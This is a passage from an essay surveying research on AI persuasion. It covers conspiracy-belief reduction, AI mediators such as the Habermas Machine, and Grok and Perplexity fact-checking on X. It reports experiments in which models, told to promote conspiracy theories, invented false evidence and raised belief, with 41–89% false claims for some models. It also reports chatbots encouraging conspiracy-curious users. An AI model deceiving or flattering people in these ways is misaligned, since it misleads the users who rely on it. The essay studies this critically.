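*Just the Facts* suggests that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Few could, because the theories ranged from the Kennedy assassination to aliens at Area 51, and each participant had their own version. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI changed attitudes on social and political issues more than the experts did.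 Anyone who can run such a system therefore has the same advantage that would let an honest adviser correct mistakes.

### When little evidence exists

Old conspiracy theories are in one respect easy to argue against, because people have spent decades collecting the evidence. An adviser in the first weeks of a pandemic would have much less to work with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on theories that were only days old. One, with 472 people, took place just after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another, with 1,042 people, just after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

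In both cases, the AI lowered belief in the participant's theory by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. This effect was smaller than in the experiments on older theories, though the samples and models differed. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much their beliefs changed.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts than it does when discussing older conspiracy theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, asked them what would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. This qualifies the conclusion of *Just the Facts*, since an AI can also weaken a belief by showing how little evidence supports it. But two people who stop believing in a plot can still disagree about what happened. In the Trump experiment, the conversations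 didn't raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one.

Some participants read a list of the known facts instead of having either conversation. The AI lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the assassination attempt on Trump, and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death. The list therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than a conversation about something else.

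This is a problem for a shared adviser, because a published forecast resembles the list, while a private chat resembles the dialogue in addressing one person's reasons. A published forecast could create common knowledge but may persuade few people, and those persuaded in private chats are left unsure what others have heard. An adviser might therefore need to publish one answer and then defend it to people individually.

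### Whether the method favours the truth

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue for the side that the evidence supported. If an AI could persuade people of falsehoods just as well, its success would not be evidence that it was right.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

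The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued, and how many of its claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Rise when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
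| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage. One participant gave a 49% chance to the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. After standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant raised that to 99%.

People also couldn't tell when the AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative, more collaborative and no more biased than the AI that argued against it, and they rated its arguments as stronger. With the safeguards removed, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a conspiracy and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. Flattery may explain part of this, since participants had chosen theories they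 already found half-plausible.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the AI pushed. A widely trusted AI adviser would therefore be more dangerous if someone later changed its instructions.

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but reduced the effect of arguing against them little or not at all. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. This explains part of the drop, but the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

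Even then, an AI could mislead people with true statements. It can mention that a government once lied about a secret programme and leave the listener to conclude that the government is lying about this one. Checking each claim would not catch that, so an adviser certified by counting its errors could still mislead people.

A developer can make a model less likely to promote falsehoods. The fourth experiment tested models from four leading companies, all of which were permitted to lie. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, three of the models mostly complied, but GPT-5.2 did so only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theories instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for them. Users of a shared adviser would need to know which kind of model they had, and they couldn't tell from how convincing it was.

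Three other results are more encouraging. Corrections worked. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant whose belief in a conspiracy about aircraft trails had reached 99% went down to 10%. These were ideal conditions, however. The correction came at once and the second AI had a full transcript of the first conversation, whereas people outside a laboratory may never learn that they need correcting.

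Arguments against conspiracies were also more likely to produce very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by about 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for conspiracies, they raised belief substantially, but willingness to share supporting posts rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they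 privately believe. If so, the views people see around them would be more accurate than the views people hold privately, which would help an honest adviser. However, the posts were hypothetical, and nobody had to publish one.

### Arguments about policies and candidates

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested AI persuasion on ordinary political issues rather than conspiracy theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI that was trying to shift their opinion in a set direction, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

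The average effect was 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts were again the most persuasive. Telling the AI to provide plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

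The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use plenty of facts and 78% under other instructions. The March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. In models without a commercial developer's training, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

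The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. The false claims probably appeared because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a ban on false claims cut the effect by two thirds. The results probably differ because most policies have true arguments on both sides, so lying adds little, while few true facts support a false conspiracy theory.

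Commercial as well as political motives could make a shared adviser less accurate. A company could do this unintentionally by training its system to win arguments, or to please users who like confident, detailed answers. Nobody in the conversation would notice, because the number of facts is what convinces people.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues, concerned elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Three rounds of messages moved support by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, a small effect but larger than political advertising usually has. Scientific American reports larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest effects, which reached double digits, came from an experiment with about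 500 people in Massachusetts on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had strong views on Harris and Trump long before the experiment, while fewer would have had strong views on psychedelics. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

The AI was most persuasive when it discussed policies and gave specific evidence. In Canada and Poland, it was much less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts. Most of its claims were accurate, but in every country and with every model, claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the AI to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. A right-wing voter who checked the claims would have found more mistakes in those supporting their own side, and might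 reasonably doubt that such a system could be a neutral adviser.

Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found dialogue 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In *Just the Facts*, a single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, though that message answered the participant's own reasons. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the listener nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. If one good message has most of a dialogue's effect, an adviser could reach people who would never debate a chatbot at length.

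### How long the changes last and what they affect

The effect on conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study lasted at least two months, but political opinions drifted back faster. After a month, a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, and the American election study found that about a third did. One possible reason is that campaigns and news stories keep pushing people back towards their old political opinions, while few people hear new arguments about the moon landings. A shared adviser would then have to keep repeating its arguments on the questions that divide people most.

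Talking people out of one conspiracy theory may make them slower to accept the next, but not reliably. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this using later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment a month later, 872 participants answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. Those who had talked to the AI about Kirk were no less likely to suspect a conspiracy, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that hidden groups control world events.

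There is less evidence about behavior, because these studies mostly asked people what they would do. The 2024 conversations changed participants' stated intentions in matters related to their theory. The Kirk experiment found no effect on support for political violence, although support was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

Polarization includes dislike of other groups as well as differences of opinion, and correcting a false belief may reduce that dislike. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory substantially reduced their belief in it, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. But the experiment concerned prejudice against a minority, and Republicans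 and Democrats may dislike each other for reasons that no fact would change.

In the American election study, the AI moved opponents of a candidate more than it moved supporters. An adviser that made the best case for each side to everyone might therefore bring the two camps closer. But the experiment didn't let voters choose their AI, and if they could, many would pick the one that supported their own candidate.

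### Who took part, and in what

The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels. In *Just the Facts*, 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. They signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, which makes it less likely that only open-minded believers took part. But the most committed believers may not join such panels.

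The researchers arranged the conversations, most of which lasted less than ten minutes. Participants in the British experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so people don't seem to find such discussions unpleasant. This doesn't show that they would start one unprompted on a subject where they expect to hear that they are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

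The conspiracy experiments are also almost entirely American, and the questions they cover mostly have clear answers. The researchers could tell the AI which side to take because the evidence had already settled them. In a dispute over whether a tariff will reduce employment, the adviser would have to work out the answer itself, and that answer might be a 60% probability. None of these experiments tried to move one person down from certainty and another up from disbelief to the same probability in between, as Shulman wants HonestGPT to do.

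Each participant also talked to the AI alone, with no opponent to reach an agreement with.

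## Experiments with AI mediators in divided groups

Other experiments put people who disagree in the same group and have an AI help them write something they can all support. The AI mediates instead of arguing, so it doesn't need to determine which side is right.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would agree. The system works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

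1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to get several winners, which the participants then rank themselves.
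5. Participants criticise the top statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft revised statements, which they rank again.
6. They choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Suppose Asha wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Carol is undecided. Draft A would lower it for all elections. Draft B would try the change in local elections and then review it. The second model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, on a scale from 0 to 10.

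| Participant | Draft A | Draft B | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 8 | 6 | A above B |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | B above A |
| Carol | 5 | 7 | B above A |

Draft B wins by two rankings to one. Asha objects that a review could delay the change forever, and Ben objects that the draft doesn't specify what the review would measure. In the revised draft, the review has a set date and will look at turnout among young voters. All three then vote on the new text.

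With two drafts, the election is a simple majority vote. With more, the system uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts and stops near-identical ones from splitting the vote. Only the order of a person's preferences counts, so B would still win if Asha exaggerated and the model predicted 10 for Draft A and 0 for Draft B. A system that added up scores would switch from B to A.

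### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most recruited online. In one, 439 people worked in 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as a mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions. The machine's main advantage was speed, since it took seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

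In the three main experiments, the 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment with 245 people, revisions that used the participants' criticisms ranked higher than revisions that ignored them, which suggests that people didn't prefer the revised statements only because they came last.

Tessler and colleagues measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits 80–20 scores 60, and one that splits evenly scores 0. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to a group moving from 70–30 to 74–26. In the first main experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

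Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement. Their groups stayed as divided as before, so exposure to opposing views was not enough on its own. However, groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure reduced division regardless of who wrote the statement.

A mediator that aims for broad approval could side with the majority. To test for this, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement, and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. The minority made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because minority members had more to criticise. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often (in 29%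 to 32% of rounds) than towards the minority (20% to 26%).

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In three weekly one-hour sessions, small groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Division fell as it had in the other experiments. On some questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

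Since every group used the same machine, a slant in its statements could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no clear link between how far the statements leaned towards one side and how many people moved to that side. But no groups discussed these nine questions without the machine, so some people may have moved because they spent an hour thinking about a topic such as prisons or asylum.

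The team that built the machine also ran these experiments. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues report no new experiment, but ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the result affected real policy.

### Endorsing a statement and changing one's mind

People can endorse a group statement without changing their opinions. After each round of the main experiments, participants said whether their view had changed and which text now expressed it best. In 60% of cases they reported no change, and in 30% they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in 67% of cases they chose the final group statement over what they had originally written. The 60% and the 67% must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases someone reported no change of view and still preferred the group's wording to their own.

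In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the sake of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. People may also accept a statement because they think the process was fair. For both reasons, high endorsement is poor evidence that people were persuaded. The 8-point fall in division is better evidence, because the researchers asked people for their own positions before and after.

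The machine doesn't check facts, so a group's statement can repeat a mistake all its members share. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine as a tool for people who are already informed, with a separate system needed to inform them.

However, a mediator can help with disputes that no forecast would settle. The two parents who agree that the risk from an outbreak is 10% but disagree about closing the schools might accept a two-week closure followed by a review, without either having to change their values.

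### AI help in conversations between opponents

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an AI that helps opponents while they talk to each other, which users of the Habermas Machine never do. They had 1,574 Americans chat online, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which regularly offered three ways to reword a message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could choose one, edit it or send the original. People accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

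People whose partner had an assistant rated their conversations about 4 percentage points higher for quality than people in ordinary chats did. The quality rating mainly measured how far they felt understood and respected. They also became more willing to listen to and respect political opponents in general, which political scientists call democratic reciprocity. This rose by 2.5 points among partners who received at least one round of help, and by about 6 points among those whose chats ran to full length. The people who had the assistant had a similar gain in reciprocity but didn't rate their conversations more highly.

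Opinions on gun laws changed no more in chats with the assistant than in ordinary chats. The researchers wanted this result, because they had designed the assistant to change the tone of messages but not the argument. They found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Argyle and colleagues' 2025 persuasion experiments had almost the opposite result. AI messages moderated some people's opinions, but had weak and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity. So issue polarization can fall without people becoming more tolerant of their opponents, and vice versa. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that one may even worsen while the other improves. Comments written with AI help tend to reinforce the position of the post they answer, but contain fewer insults.

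Some conversations reduce both kinds of polarization. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against participants' political views, which made those views less extreme. When the chatbot also accepted other positions and asked questions, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. In an experiment with 1,983 Americans, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of polarization fell when a member of the participant's own party disagreed with them or a member of the other party agreed with them. But participants found these conversations less satisfying, so a company that wanted to please its users might avoid offering them.

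The way an argument is made also affects the replies it gets. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues asked people to write a post on a political issue, then showed them a counterargument written by a language model but presented as coming from another user, who was fictitious. The counterarguments varied in tone, evidence, openness to compromise and party label. According to The Decoder, combining the best features raised the share of constructive replies from 24% to 47%, while the party label made little difference.

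Most of these studies measured what people said shortly after a conversation. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people would choose a real conversation with a supporter of the other party. Participants who had discussed immigration with a chatbot playing such a supporter were 6 percentage points more likely to do so than a control group. The effect is small, but many people avoid such conversations.

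### A field trial during a war

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by agreeing. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran a trial with much higher stakes, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to draft joint statements.

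Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. Each group listed its values and the acts it considered unacceptable. The organisers shared the results to build trust. For example, Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as a red line, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians as something they would not do.

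About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. They wrote statements anonymously and voted on some of each other's, and software estimated the missing votes. One of the two scores used to select statements was the lowest level of support in any group. By that measure, a statement backed by 95% of one group and 60% of another scores 60, so it ranks below one backed by 80% of every group. GPT-4 combined the selected statements into a short list, which native speakers checked and representatives of each side reviewed. The participants then voted on the finished text, and the organisers counted only actual votes, not estimates.

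Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% support in every group. The highest-ranked demand called for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Five messages to people in the region each won at least 84% support.

The participants had volunteered for the trial and already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would accept. The organisers also published only selected results and had no comparison group to show how much the AI contributed. The AI's clearest benefits were practical. It shortened the drafting process, which can take months, to a few hours, and made a dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English manageable.

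People resolved at least one difficult point without the AI. Israeli participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line, and some people reviewing the results feared that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers settled this by distinguishing between claiming the attack was morally right and explaining its causes.

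Konya and colleagues report that the United Nations has used the same online platform, Remesh, for more than 60 dialogues, in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti.

### What participants have to trust

A reputation for bias should do less damage to an AI mediator than to an AI used as a source of facts, though this prediction needs its own test. People can compare a mediator's draft with their own opinions and reject it, whereas someone who asks an AI whether a vaccine is safe usually has to trust the answer. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on AI as a source of facts, in which ChatGPT was 28% less effective at correcting a false economic belief when people were told it was biased against their party.

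Participants still need to place some trust in the drafter, because they can't see the acceptable drafts it passed over. Suppose five neighbours would each accept any parking charge between £3 and £7 rather than have no agreement. A mediator that always proposes £7 will win unanimous support. In the Israeli-Palestinian trial, people from each side reviewed the questions and the draft statements, which gives some protection against such steering.

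Participants also rely on the AI to report what the others think. Five people could ask each other, but Tessler and colleagues point out in their follow-up that in a group of 1,000 it would be hard to tell whether the AI had made up some of the opinions. They suggest dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten and combining the tables' statements in stages, so that people can inspect the text at each stage. They also suggest showing participants how the system predicts they would rank the drafts, so that they can correct it. The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

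Some of the Habermas Machine's success may have come from deference, since participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may have trusted the system because it seemed objective and because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Other people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If most of the sceptics belong to one camp, a mediator may find common ground mainly within the other.

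### Whether smooth wording hides conflict

A system that searches for widely acceptable wording will tend to find statements like "public transport should be affordable", which people who want free buses and people who want lower taxes could both endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions.

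Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours bland statements, which may be too vague to serve as the basis of a peace agreement. Their results fit this worry. The most popular of the ten joint statements, with at least 96% support in every group, recognised both peoples' right to self-determination but didn't mention borders. The least popular, with 84% support, demanded an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion.

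The main reply is that participants vote on the text and can amend it. Anyone who thinks a draft plays down their objection can say so, and the Habermas Machine's revisions gave minority opinions more weight. A statement can also set out what the group accepts and where it remains split.

This works when people notice what is missing, but if each side reads the same words differently and sincerely approves them, nobody has a reason to object. A mediator could check for this by asking everyone what the statement would require in practice, for example whether a £2 bus fare counts as affordable. If the answers differed, the group would know that it had agreed only on the wording.

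This checking would be more important in larger groups, but also more work. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce short statements with little content. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on scale, since people still have to read drafts, write responses and return as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would no longer read and amend each draft themselves.

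## What AI fact-checking in everyday use shows

On X (formerly Twitter), people often ask an AI to judge claims in the middle of an argument. They do this of their own accord, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers recruited the participants and set the task. Anyone who doubts a post can reply to it, tag the chatbot Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in the same thread, where both sides can read its answer. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar bot on X.

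### Who asks, and about what

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to two AI bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, and most were about politics, economics or current events.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in many languages, from March to May 2025. They counted 17.8% as requests to verify a claim and another 36.6% as requests for information. About 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread, so people mostly used Grok to respond to what someone else had posted.

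In that sample, 76.8% of users used Grok only once, which probably makes its use look more casual than it is. Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots in a little over half a year, so a sample of 169,137 could easily include a regular user only once.

Grok's replies are public, but Bobek and colleagues found that they rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. A verdict that hardly anyone reads is not common knowledge, so these replies don't solve the problem with private chatbots, which leave people unsure what others have heard.

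*@Grok Is This True?* also reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people, so it doesn't seem to be specific to the bots. Still, if one side's popular posts are more often false, an accurate shared adviser will rule against that side more often, and its supporters may take this as proof of bias.

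### What the agreement rates mean

X in 2025 roughly resembled the arrangement Shulman prefers, in which each camp consults its own system and the answers match. Republicans favoured one bot and Democrats the other, but the bots' answers often differed. On posts that both bots rated, Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

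| Who rated the posts | How often their ratings agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers and one another | 64.0% |

The professionals agreed with each other on only 64% of ratings, so the bots' figures should be compared with that rate rather than with 100%. Both bots fell short of it by a statistically significant margin, but the sample of 100 posts is too small to show which subjects they did worst on.

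How often two fact-checkers agree is not a reliable measure of their accuracy. If each gets 80% of true-or-false questions right and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of the questions and be right on 94% of those. Two fact-checkers who never read the posts and each call 80% of them false at random will also agree 68% of the time, but their agreement gives no evidence about whether the posts are true. Two copies of a single system that is right 80% of the time will agree on every question and still be wrong on one in five.

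Contradictions are more informative, because when one bot calls a claim true and the other calls it false, at least one of them is wrong, unless they understood the post differently. A contradiction rate of 13.6% means that at least 6.8% of the two bots' combined ratings on these posts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because both bots may also be wrong when they agree.

These posts are also harder than average, because people ask for a fact-check when a claim is in dispute. The bots would probably agree more often on a random selection of factual questions, but a shared adviser is supposed to help with the disputed ones.

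When the researchers tested versions of Grok through its API, the interface that software developers use, those versions agreed with the human fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their agreement rate was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves. This matters to anyone who would inspect such an adviser, because an inspector who tested Grok through the API would have overestimated how often the public bot agreed with fact-checkers.

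### When people know which bot is speaking

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, having preregistered their analysis. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when the researchers disclosed which AI had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity.

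In the conspiracy experiments, it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. So the word "AI" may be fairly neutral, but a particular brand can have a political reputation. That reputation complicates the idea that each camp should have its own adviser. A brand associated with one party may persuade that party's supporters, but it can make the other side trust the same verdict less when they see it in a public thread.

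### Tests of accuracy

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a more direct test, which gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly on their own and better when given evidence selected for them.

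Using six labels makes the test strict, because even a small error, such as answering "mostly true" where PolitiFact chose "half true", counts as wrong. But many of the claims were years old, so PolitiFact's verdicts may have been in the models' training data. That would help the models on this test but not with a new rumour.

Curated evidence improves accuracy, but users must then trust whoever curates it. Two parties could agree on which model to use and then disagree about what it may read. They might still find that easier to settle than the original dispute, since both can inspect a list of sources, which few people can do with a neural network.

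Breaking news is harder still to fact-check. The publication Indicator, which tracks the posts that attract the most requests to Grok, strongly advises against trusting a single Grok answer about fast-moving events or images of war. It adds that, taken together, Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong, and that they tend to improve as time passes. Indicator also finds the requests useful, because when many people ask whether a post is true, it may be viral misinformation, whatever Grok replies.

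War produces many such posts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content had far greater volume and reach during that year's war between a U.S.–Israeli coalition and Iran than in earlier conflicts. A trusted referee would be most valuable in disputes like these, but they are also where chatbots have the least reliable material.

Chatbots can also fail by being agreeable. FitzGerald, of Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a "casually curious" user who asks about conspiracy theories. Many let the conversation continue, and some encouraged it. The AI in the conspiracy experiments had instructions to argue against the theory, which ordinary chatbots don't have.

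### Whether leading models agree with each other

Some comparisons have found much more agreement than there was between the bots on X. PsyPost describes a study by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia and colleagues, which found that Grok, marketed as an "anti-woke" AI, reached conclusions on controversial topics that closely matched those of other leading models. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes an experiment in which the journalist Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp the same 15 questions in several languages. All three tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers don't hold them.

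Matthews's *Pro-social media* describes a bitter dispute on X about whether Renee Good had been trying to run over the immigration officer who shot and killed her in her car in Minneapolis. Some people asked Grok, which answered that she had not, and this annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats.

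These findings can be reconciled with the 52.6% on X. Models answer questions about well-known controversies from what they learned in training, and the leading models train on similar text. To judge an obscure post, a model has to search for evidence, interpret a picture and decide what the author meant, and two systems can differ at each step. The bots on X were also 2025 products that had to reply in public within seconds or minutes.

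The models' similarity limits what their agreement can prove, as with the rival systems in Shulman's plan. The Argument points out that the leading developers even hire from the same few thousand researchers. And when the models agree on liberal values, their agreement isn't about a fact, so a conservative has no reason to treat it as evidence that those values are right.

### AI-written Community Notes

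X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which AI writes notes and people's ratings decide which ones appear. Volunteers also propose short notes, with sources, that correct or add context to a post. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another support it, a principle called bridging.

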